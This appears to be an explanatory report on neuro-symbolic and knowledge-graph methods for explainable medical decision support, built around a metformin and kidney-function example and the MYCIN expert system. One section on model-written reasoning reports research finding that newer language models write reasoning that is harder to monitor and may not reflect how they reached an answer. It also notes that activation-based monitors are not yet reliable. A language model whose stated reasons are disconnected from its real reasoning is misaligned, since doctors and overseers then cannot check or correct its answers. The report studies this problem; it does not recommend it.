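# Neuro-symbolic and knowledge-graph approaches to explainable reasoning in medicine and other high-stakes domains

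## What knowledge-based and neuro-symbolic medical systems are

Clinical decision support is software that helps doctors, nurses and pharmacists decide what to do for a patient by showing relevant information or recommending a course of action. A familiar example is a drug alert on a prescribing screen. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026) describes how this software is traditionally divided into systems that use rules written by experts and systems that learn patterns from the records of past patients. Much recent work tries to combine the two, partly in the hope of producing reasons that a doctor can check.

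A symbolic system reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit statements, both stored in its knowledge base. Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence*, point out that people can inspect such systems in detail and add expert knowledge directly, but that the systems are hard to train and errors in the data easily disrupt them.

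Neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths. A neural network is a statistical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the model's outputs fit the examples. It handles raw and noisy data well. A large network is also an opaque model, because a person cannot tell from its parameters alone why it gave an output. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training alone enables it to summarise a clinical note or suggest a diagnosis. Its medical knowledge is stored in its parameters, so it is also opaque, even when it writes fluent reasons for its answers.

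Besides rules, written knowledge can take the form of ontologies and knowledge graphs. An ontology formally defines concepts and the relations between them. If it defines type 2 diabetes as a kind of diabetes, a program can apply what is true of diabetes in general to type 2 diabetes. The best-known medical ontology is SNOMED CT, which covers clinical concepts broadly, whereas the ICD codes serve mainly billing and epidemiology. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, such as *drug, treats, disease*. One large example, PrimeKG, combines 20 curated sources for precision medicine research and has more than 129,000 entities and 4 million connections.

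A neuro-symbolic system uses both a neural network and an explicit knowledge base to produce its output. *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built with the SimpleMind software, that checks the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays. Its knowledge base holds the instructions for placing a tube and the spatial relations between parts of the chest. The program uses these to work out which area of the image to search, and a neural network then searches it.

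### One piece of knowledge in three forms

Suppose a doctor is considering metformin, a common tablet for lowering blood sugar, for a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 27. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, is a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. Laboratories usually calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The kidneys clear much of the metformin from the body, so when they work badly the drug builds up and raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of lactate in the blood. The US label, for example A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets* (2026), therefore contraindicates metformin (rules it out) when the eGFR is below 30. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), introduced this cutoff to replace one based on creatinine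 alone.

Written as a rule, the knowledge looks like this:

`IF eGFR < 30 THEN metformin = contraindicated`

The program compares the patient's eGFR of 27 with the cutoff of 30 and concludes that the patient should not take metformin. The chain of facts and rules behind a conclusion is called its derivation. This one has two lines, and a doctor can check both by confirming that 27 is the patient's latest result and that the label sets the cutoff at 30. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can say exactly which line is wrong. The label also recommends against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, and it calls for reassessing benefit and risk in people already taking the drug if their eGFR falls below 45. A program with only the rule above would give no warning at 38, and a doctor could see that gap by reading the rule.

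As a triple in a knowledge graph, the same knowledge becomes:

`(metformin, contraindicated in, severe renal impairment)`

A plain triple has room for only two entities and a relation, so the number is lost, and something else has to connect an eGFR of 27 with "severe renal impairment". An ontology definition or another rule could do this by putting every eGFR below 30 in that class, as the label does in its list of contraindications. The doctor can inspect the triple, the facts connected to it, and its provenance (where the fact came from) if the graph's builders recorded it, as some do. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues, for example, describe a precision-medicine graph whose relations carry evidence levels and confidence scores.

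A neural network would have to pick the knowledge up from records. Say its developers train it on several hundred thousand patients with diabetes to predict whether the doctor prescribed metformin. For each patient it computes

*p = f(x, w)*

where *x* is the list of inputs (age, eGFR, blood sugar, other drugs), *w* is the parameters, and *p* is a probability between 0 and 1. To make up some figures, *p* might be 0.04 for our patient and 0.8 for someone identical except for an eGFR of 60. Nothing in *w* reads "30". The doctor can look at the inputs and the output, and can change the eGFR and watch *p* move. With enough trials a sharp drop near 30 might show up. But the drop would look the same whether it came from harm to patients or from the habits of prescribers, and the two can come apart. When the FDA revised the label, it noted that doctors often used metformin outside the labelling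 of the time. A network trained on those records would have learned that practice along with everything else.

A patient at 31 whose kidneys are failing fast is arguably in more danger than one who has been stable at 29 for years, but the rule ranks them the other way around. A network given the earlier results could detect the difference without anyone having written a rule for it.

### Where the example breaks

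All three forms depend on the number 27 being attached to the right concept. A language model or simpler program that reads "eGFR 27" in a note has to map "eGFR" to a concept in an ontology or graph, a step called entity linking. It can mistake the kidney test for the gene EGFR, written in capitals. That gene shares its name with the protein it codes for, the epidermal growth factor receptor, which sits on the surface of cells and is the target of several cancer drugs.

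Capitalization doesn't reliably distinguish the kidney test from the growth factor receptor. The English health service's code set for the kidney test, reproduced in OpenCodelists' *Estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2020), is called EGFR_COD. Nichols, in *Renal Function observables*, searched the UK edition of SNOMED CT for "egfr" and got 31 concepts. Six were kidney measures. The other 25 related to the growth factor receptor or its close relatives, and nearly all of those were cancer drugs or classes of cancer drug.

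The medical context can also be misleading. According to a 2022 review, *The Role of the Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor in Diabetic Kidney Disease*, many types of kidney cell carry the receptor, including cells in the glomerulus, the filter whose performance the test estimates. A chain of facts linking diabetes to kidney damage through EGFR would look sensible to a reader but have nothing to do with this patient's result.

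This mix-up has happened in practice, without a language model. *eGFR (Estimated glomerular filtration rate) mapped to Biomarker EGFR* (barveaditya, 2023), posted on GitHub in June 2023, reported it in files that the research network OHDSI had published for converting US health records into a common format. Two of the files mapped the kidney test to the concept for the receptor, and most variants of the test had the same error. A maintainer replied that the team's local copy looked fine, and the team agreed to replace the public files. Any program that relied on the public files before they were replaced would have repeated the error every time.

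The metformin rule needs a filtration rate, but the 27 has been recorded as a value for a growth factor receptor. The program therefore finds no filtration rate and raises no alert, unless someone has programmed it to treat a missing value as a warning. Without an alert, the patient gets the drug, even though every statement in the knowledge base is true and every inference is valid.

Current language models probably don't make this mistake often, because they are generally good at working out abbreviations from context. In a 2026 benchmark, *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, four models read 100 invented cases of chronic kidney disease with a median eGFR of 24 and looked for drugs that the patients should have been taking. They found between 80% (DeepSeek R1) and 97% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of the omissions, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1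 Pro in between. They could hardly have done so if they regularly mistook the kidney test for a receptor. Invented cases are tidier than hospital notes, though, and entity linking over a whole ontology is a bigger task than reading one abbreviation. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* cites an exploratory study that translated German notes into English and linked them to SNOMED CT, with an F1 score of 0.5. F1 combines the share of links that were right with the share of concepts the program found, and a perfect score is 1.

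Even a correct link leaves some ambiguity, because "eGFR" covers several measurements. The five codes in the health service's set include estimates from creatinine, an estimate from the blood protein cystatin C, and an older equation with and without an adjustment for African American origin. A patient could be at 29 by one equation and 32 by another. The rule only compares a number with 30, so whoever writes it has to decide which equation the number should come from. Scientists have since rejected the racial adjustment, but *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models often gave race-based equations when asked how to estimate the filtration rate.

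### What counts as neuro-symbolic

Researchers disagree about what counts as "neuro-symbolic". For Hitzler and colleagues, the term means combining artificial neural networks with knowledge expressed in a formal language that algorithms manipulate. They doubt whether a network given background facts as ordinary sentences strictly qualifies. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021) uses the term more loosely, for almost any combination of data-driven and knowledge-driven methods.

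In a July 2026 white paper, Jiménez-Ruiz and 24 co-authors, including Hitzler, treat the definition as an open problem. One question is whether the learning part has to be neural. In inductive logic programming, a program searches for rules that fit a set of examples. Given enough past patients marked as safe or unsafe on metformin, it might find the IF-THEN rule above, including the cutoff. This is learning, and it produces a readable result, but it doesn't use a neural network. The white paper leaves the question open in principle, and its proposed architecture allows neural or non-neural learners.

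The paper also asks whether the reasoning has to be strict logic, or whether "differentiable" methods, which replace true and false with values that training can adjust in small steps, also count. Another question is whether language models, which already do something like reasoning over words, are neuro-symbolic on their own. If they are, the label would fit nearly every new medical AI system and would no longer be very informative.

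The most important practical question is how closely the two parts must work together, and in particular whether a language model that retrieves facts from a knowledge graph counts as neuro-symbolic. Many people already use the term this way. *MedVA* (2026), which presents a system for displaying medical scans, lists language models guided by a knowledge graph among its examples of neuro-symbolic work. A 2026 systematic review, *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, covers language models paired with rules, ontologies or graphs. It selected 21 studies from 3,166 records and reports that researchers inconsistently describe how the parts are joined.

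The metformin case shows why this distinction matters. Suppose a program retrieves the triple about severe renal impairment and adds it to the language model's input, and the model then writes a recommendation. The fact was available, but the recommendation need not follow from it. Now suppose the language model only extracts "eGFR = 27" from the note, and the rule decides. The conclusion then follows from the rule, and the remaining risk is that the model misread the note. Both systems combine a language model with explicit knowledge, but the triple cited under the first recommendation gives a doctor much less reason to rely on it than the derivation of the second does.

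If the test is whether a neural network and an explicit knowledge base both help produce the output, then retrieval from a graph loosely passes, but some of the white paper's own examples fail. Doctor XAI uses an ontology of diagnosis codes to explain a neural network's predictions after the network has made them, so the ontology doesn't affect the predictions. GDS-MIL uses microscope images of tissue to predict how a cancer will respond to treatment. Its "knowledge component" is a graph of the spatial relations between regions of the tissue, which contains no medical statement that a doctor could call true or false. Both may be good systems, but their results are poor evidence about what written medical knowledge contributes to a decision.

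There is more agreement about how the systems are put together. *Design patterns for neuro-symbolic medical decision support systems* (van Harmelen, 2026), a keynote abstract from May 2026, reports that some 40 medical systems are all refinements of five basic designs, which are built from a handful of components. The analysis uses "boxology", a graphical notation that shows what data or symbols go into each process and what comes out. In this notation, the safer of the two metformin set-ups would be a short chain in which a neural network takes in text and outputs a symbol (eGFR = 27), and a reasoning step then draws a conclusion from that symbol and the rule. Such diagrams can show that systems for quite different diseases have the same structure.

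An earlier paper by Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2025), *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems*, applied the same method to 68 systems and also arrived at five designs. Ng and colleagues started with five designs that Kierner and colleagues had already described in words and informal diagrams, made those descriptions precise, and fitted the published systems to them. This is decent evidence that five designs are enough to cover the field so far, but it is less clear whether a team starting from scratch would have drawn the same five.

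## Why a medical decision should come with reasons that can be checked

The case for resting medical decisions on written knowledge has four premises:

1. High-stakes decisions need reasons that someone can check.
2. Opaque models do not supply such reasons.
3. Explicit knowledge does supply them.
4. People can build the knowledge that medicine needs and keep it correct.

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues argue along these lines in their white paper. They say that explanation is a key component of a medical AI system and that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) lacks it. They consider symbolic systems transparent, but hard to develop and maintain. This report first examines whether medical decisions need checkable reasons and whether opaque models are unable to give them, because if either claim is wrong, there is much less reason to build a knowledge base. Later sections test the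 two claims about explicit knowledge.

### Five things that people call explanations

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation", which covers at least five different things. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and correct if its statements are true of the patient and of medicine. An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another, as in the case of the patient with an eGFR of 27.

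If a program prints the steps it ran, such as the two lines behind the metformin warning, the derivation is necessarily faithful to how the program reached its conclusion. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano note in *Symbols and Neurons*. But a faithful derivation can still be wrong. A program that kept using the creatinine cutoff after the FDA replaced it in 2016 would print its steps accurately, and a doctor who had learned the old cutoff would find them convincing.

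A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. SHAP, a widely used method, takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs:

*prediction = average + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ*

Each φ is one input's contribution. In an invented example, the network that predicts metformin prescriptions has an average output of 0.60 and gives our patient 0.04. SHAP might assign −0.48 to the eGFR, −0.05 to age and −0.03 to the other drugs. A doctor could easily read the −0.48 as a sign that the network has learned the danger of metformin in kidney failure, when it may reflect only prescribers' habits.

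Language models can also write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. Suppose a patient's note gives an eGFR of 27 and includes the sentence "renal team stopped metformin in March", and the model writes that metformin is unsuitable because 27 is below the cutoff of 30. This reason is correct and plausible, but the model may have based its advice on the sentence about the renal team. One test is to change the eGFR to 60, leave the rest of the note alone and run the model again. If the advice stays the same, it didn't depend on the eGFR, even though the model gave that as its reason.

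A list of sources shows a doctor where to look, but not whether the sources influenced the answer or even support it. For example, a model might recommend half the usual dose of metformin at an eGFR of 27 and cite the US label, which contraindicates the drug at that level. Because the label is real and authoritative, citing it makes the advice look sound, and a doctor won't notice the error without opening the label.

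Finally, some explanations describe how a model works in general, such as a plot of its average output as one input changes. These can mislead a reader about an individual patient even when they describe the model accurately. If a higher eGFR raises the output for half the patients and lowers it equally for the other half, the plot is flat, and a reader would wrongly conclude that kidney function makes no difference to anyone.

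### Whether medicine needs reasons

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still aren't certain how lithium stabilises mood after using it for more than fifty years. Treatments based on convincing theories have also harmed people. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer coming back, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group.

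On this view, testing is what protects patients. An opaque model that passes the tests is no worse than lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how it works, and a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will harm some of its patients. Doctors' own judgements can't always be checked either. When a patient differs from the people in the trials, a doctor often relies on associations learned from experience, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

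The history is right, but it counts only against requiring doctors to explain how a treatment works. The premise requires grounds for the decision, and those can be purely empirical. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't say how it works but can say why this patient should have it: the diagnosis, the trial results, and kidneys healthy enough to clear it. Someone else can check all of that. The metformin derivation doesn't include a biological mechanism either, only a test result and a cutoff.

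If empirical grounds are enough, though, then "a well-tested model recommends it" might be one of them. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this idea called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the process. They give the example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and list four kinds of evidence that such a system is reliable:

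- checks of its results against known solutions and experimental data
- analysis of whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions
- its record of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

They also suggest that some transparency would add to this evidence.

Durán and Jongsma don't think a trustworthy result settles what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms to avoid the drugs' side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) replied in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments were compelling but that they still saw reasons for fear.

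A system's reliability in tests is a strong reason to trust it where the patients and the hospital resemble those in the tests, but it may not hold elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A good average also does little for a patient whose own data are wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this point with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If each of 130 inputs has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Most such errors may be harmless, but someone looking only at the score can't tell which ones matter.

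Rudin adds that people deciding a case often have information that isn't in the model. The COMPAS score leaves out how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, though many may not know they need to. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient's kidneys are failing fast. The doctor can see that the metformin rule doesn't include the rate of decline, and can adjust for it. If the doctor had only an unexplained score, they might count the decline twice or not at all.

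Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy, since developers can do both. They also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because complex tools fail in ways that the user has to recognise. In their view, an algorithm that speeds up image reconstruction may need no explanation, while one that predicts complications may need it so that doctors can assess the reasons for the risk. Checkable reasons seem to matter most when a person has to decide whether to follow the output for a particular patient, which seems a better premise than a blanket rule.

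### Rudin's alternative

Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, has a form restricted so that people can follow it. Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that this restriction reduces accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as tables of test results. Three rules about age and past crimes, which an algorithm found in the data, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as easy to interpret as the scores doctors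 already use.

These examples show that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but it may still exist for scans and free text, where deep learning has brought major gains, as Rudin accepts for images. Durán and Jongsma wonder whether insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI at all.

Rudin's alternative also differs somewhat from a knowledge base, because an interpretable model can accurately show a pattern in its training data that no doctor should act on. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. But using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change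 the weight given to asthma.

Arguably, the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and the mistake would be using that prediction to answer a different question. Carefully checking where the data came from could catch this mistake without an interpretable model. Still, it helps to have "asthma lowers the risk" written where a lung specialist can object to it. To correct the statement, the specialist has to use medical knowledge that the data didn't contain.

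### Imitating an opaque model

If a hospital keeps its opaque model, one way to explain it is with a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate it. Doctor XAI, one of the systems that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe, makes a new surrogate for each patient. The opaque model is Doctor AI, a neural network that reads a patient's hospital visits in order, as lists of ICD-9 diagnosis codes, and can predict several diagnoses at once. The method works as follows:

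1. Starting from the patient in question, it creates many synthetic patients with similar histories. The ICD-9 hierarchy determines which diagnoses are close to each other. The method hides or changes diagnoses in groups that share a parent concept, so that several codes for diabetes, for example, can disappear together.
2. It runs Doctor AI on every synthetic history and records the predictions.
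3. It converts the histories into a table that keeps track of when each diagnosis occurred, and trains a decision tree on the table to reproduce Doctor AI's predictions. A decision tree is a branching series of questions.
4. It reads off the branch that the real patient follows. An invented example would be: IF heart failure at the last visit AND kidney disease at the visit before, THEN Doctor AI predicts fluid overload.

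On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, the trees reached a fidelity of up to 0.89, and did better with the ICD-9 hierarchy than without it. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate tree's outputs match those of the opaque network. If each prediction were a single yes or no, and fidelity were the share of predictions that matched, 0.89 would mean that the tree and the network agreed on 89 histories out of 100. When several diagnoses are predicted at once, agreement can be counted in more than one way.

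A tree can have high fidelity without explaining the network. If the network outputs "no" for 89 histories out of 100, a tree that always outputs "no" scores 0.89 on a simple count but explains nothing. Fidelity also measures agreement with the network, not with patients' outcomes, so a good copy of a bad network scores well. And the tree can match the network's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin argues that this happened when the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores. The model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate one that doesn't.

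Rudin goes further, arguing that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it redundant. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know when to distrust it. The redundancy argument holds for surrogates of a whole model. An explanation of a single prediction can be exact without replacing the model, as the SHAP sum is, but it does so by leaving out how the model used the inputs.

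A saliency map, or heat map, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, but it doesn't show how the model used them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look essentially the same. In a 2022 study, seven such methods did worse than human experts at locating signs of disease on chest X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. This result counts against using the maps to locate disease. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the network, since a faithful map of a network that relies on the wrong part of the image would also disagree with the experts.

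Cinà and colleagues report a related warning by Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), who thought that post-hoc explanations could help in studying a model in general but not in making decisions about individual patients. Users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, and fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. If a method highlights a patient's body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can at least consider whether those are sensible reasons. That is a fair point, but the metformin figures above show how a doctor can recognise the input and still misjudge how the network used it.

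In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) defend these explanations while accepting that they are approximations. They cite experiments in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs, and one in which radiologists became more accurate. They add that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. However, a colleague whose reason turns out to be false will normally think again, and correcting a false rule changes a program's conclusion, but correcting a surrogate tree doesn't change the network's prediction.

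The risk grows as explanations get easier to read. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with acute heart failure. It gives the SHAP figures, the patient's notes and a curated set of clinical facts to a language model, which turns them into a narrative. The narratives scored 0.85 on what the paper calls human-aligned metrics, against 0.50 for the SHAP charts alone. Some of the gain may reflect real usefulness. But the system adds the curated facts about what each test result means only after it has made the prediction, so they can make the prediction more convincing without having contributed to it.

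### Reasons that a model writes itself

Written reasoning avoids one weakness of surrogate models because it comes from the model that gives the answer. If a problem is too hard to solve in one step, the model may need to write down intermediate results and use them, and the text then contains at least part of what produced the answer. This connection between the text and the answer weakens as the model needs to write less.

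Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less "monitorable" than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading it is less likely to catch problems. Neither finding is about medicine, and monitorability isn't quite the same as faithfulness. But comparing an eGFR of 27 with a cutoff of 30 is easy for models like these, so the reasons they write for such routine decisions could be correct every time without having been needed to reach the answer.

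Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, found remarkably few studies of how medical language models reach their conclusions, because most evaluations measure only whether the answers are right. A model can do very well on these evaluations and still give reasons that played no part in producing its answers.

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity instead of relying on the text it writes. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and working out how they interact. Lindsey describes a shift over the past year towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is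 proving easier than explaining a network completely. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this translation, but not as a primary line of defence, because they aren't reliable enough.

One such tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. It measures how small changes in the model's internal activity would affect the output, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar patterns of activity and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they describe the result as preliminary. For our patient, such a lens might show that "kidney failure" was active before the model advised against metformin. That would be better evidence than the model's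 own explanation, but the doctor would still have to look up whether 30 is the right cutoff.

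## Rules and derivations as explanations

The third premise, that explicit knowledge supplies reasons a doctor can check, is easiest to test on MYCIN, because its developers designed it to explain its advice and later wrote frankly about where the explanations fell short. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives advice using rules supplied by specialists. Shortliffe described it in a dissertation completed at Stanford in 1975 and in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (1976). It advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on MYCIN, the knowledge base reached about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables.

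### Working backwards from a question

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means starting from the question and working back to the facts that would answer it:

1. The program takes a goal, such as finding the organism behind a case of meningitis, and looks up every rule whose conclusion bears on it.
2. It checks the conditions of each rule. A condition that it can't yet settle becomes a new goal, with its own rules to look up.
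3. When the rules run out, it asks the doctor.
4. It passes the answer back up the chain, and each rule along the way succeeds or fails.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives a real chain of three rules. In shortened form they are:

`Rule 543: IF bacterial meningitis AND only circumstantial evidence AND patient takes corticosteroids THEN perhaps E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or Pseudomonas`

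`Rule 395: IF NOT immunosuppressed THEN NOT taking corticosteroids (1.0)`

`Rule 343: IF NOT a compromised host THEN NOT immunosuppressed (1.0)`

Corticosteroids are drugs that weaken the immune system, and a compromised host is a patient with poor defences against infection. The numbers measure how strongly a rule supports its conclusion, with 1.0 meaning certainty.

In Clancey's example, MYCIN has already settled every condition in Rule 543 except whether the patient is taking corticosteroids. Rule 395 could settle that, but it depends on whether the patient is immunosuppressed. Rule 343 could settle that in turn, but it depends on whether the patient is a compromised host, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for this in question 23 of the consultation. When the doctor answers no, MYCIN concludes from Rule 343 that the patient isn't immunosuppressed and from Rule 395 that the patient isn't taking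 corticosteroids, so Rule 543 fails.

MYCIN never asks directly about corticosteroids here. If the doctor says "no" to question 23 and has forgotten that the patient takes prednisone, a common corticosteroid, the program concludes with full certainty that the patient doesn't take it.

At question 23, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints Rule 343 and a note that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up Rule 395 and a third Rule 543, with the conditions that already hold listed apart from the one not yet determined. HOW works in the other direction, from a conclusion to its grounds. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the user asks how MYCIN established an organism's oxygen needs, and MYCIN cites Rule 027. When the user asks about the Gram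 stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the user answered.

MYCIN needs little extra machinery to give these answers, because it records each goal, the rules it tried, and which condition made a rule fail. The rules are built from about 60 standard elements, each with an English template, so a new rule usually needs no separate translation. After the consultation, the doctor can ask whether MYCIN considered corticosteroids. MYCIN reports that it had already ruled them out, and further questions lead to Rule 395 and then to question 23. A doctor who had forgotten the prednisone could find the mistake this way.

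These explanations are faithful, but they originally covered only the rule-based part of MYCIN, which made the diagnosis. Other code chose the drugs by balancing the organisms to cover against the number of drugs to give. MYCIN could not explain these choices until that code was rewritten, as Clancey describes in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*.

A derivation guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the rules are true and the inputs are right. It does not establish that the rules are true or the inputs right. When the computer scientist John McCarthy told MYCIN that a male patient's sample was amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, the program accepted it. A derivation also does not guarantee that nothing is missing. For example, the metformin rule gives no warning at an eGFR of 38.

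### Certainty factors

Even this guarantee needs rules that hold without exception, and most of MYCIN's rules didn't. The program therefore attached a certainty factor to each rule, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the conditions should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. When two rules with positive factors *x* and *y* support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

*x + y(1 − x)*

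With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule covers 60% of the distance to certainty, and the second covers half of what remains. The order of the rules doesn't change the result. Along a chain, the program multiplies the factors, so if a rule has a factor of 0.9 and its condition has 0.7, the conclusion gets 0.63.

The formula looks improvised, but Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that it agrees with probability theory under certain assumptions. The link is the likelihood ratio, λ, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016) gives the conversion for a finding that supports the hypothesis:

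*certainty factor = 1 − 1/λ*

A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by the ratio for each independent finding. Here the ratios multiply to 5, which converts back to a factor of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the same as MYCIN's answer.

If 10% of similar patients have the infection, that 0.8 raises the odds from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of about 36%, not 80%.

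Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the findings are independent both among patients who have the infection and among those who don't. Fever and a high white cell count often aren't, because both reflect how severe an infection is. Suppose a patient with a fever is just as likely to have a high white count without the suspected infection as with it. The white count then adds no evidence, so the correct ratio stays at 2.5. In the same group of patients, the probability of infection is about 22%, but MYCIN's formula would still combine the two certainty factors into 0.8.

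Heckerman adds that with several competing hypotheses, the assumption about patients without the infection is almost impossible to satisfy. Patients without *E. coli* have a mixture of other infections. A finding typical of one of these makes that infection's other signs more likely, so the findings are correlated across the whole group even if they are independent within each infection.

MYCIN's developers knew that their rules broke the assumption. They wrote overlapping rules on purpose so that the program could still reach a conclusion when a test result was missing. To limit double counting, they put related findings into a single rule where they could, or lowered the rules' certainty factors. *Major Lessons from This Work* also warns that many small pieces of evidence can push every hypothesis towards 0.99. Ten rules at 0.4 are enough, since 1 − 0.6¹⁰ is 0.994.

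According to the same chapter, the numbers combine how likely an organism is with how dangerous it would be to leave untreated. A doctor who reads "suggestive evidence (0.6)" in an explanation therefore can't tell how much of the 0.6 reflects likelihood and how much reflects danger.

### The same evidence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Arrows usually run from cause to effect, and each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of the items that point to it. The builder can link the fever and the white count by drawing an arrow from the first to the second and entering how common a high count is among feverish patients with and without the infection. If the two figures are equal, a high count doesn't change the probability of infection in a patient already known to have a fever.

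Networks also handle competing causes. A petechial rash (tiny spots of bleeding under the skin) suggests *Neisseria*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, but leukaemia can also produce the rash. Clancey describes a MYCIN rule that counted the rash as evidence for *Neisseria* only if the patient did not have leukaemia. A network has arrows from both diseases to the rash. In a made-up example, 10% of patients have *Neisseria*, 2% independently have leukaemia, and the rash appears if and only if the patient has at least one of them. The rash then raises the probability of *Neisseria* from 10% to about 85%. Learning that the patient has leukaemia brings it back to 10%, because the leukaemia fully accounts for the rash. If nobody has checked for a rash, learning about the leukaemia does not change the probability of *Neisseria*.

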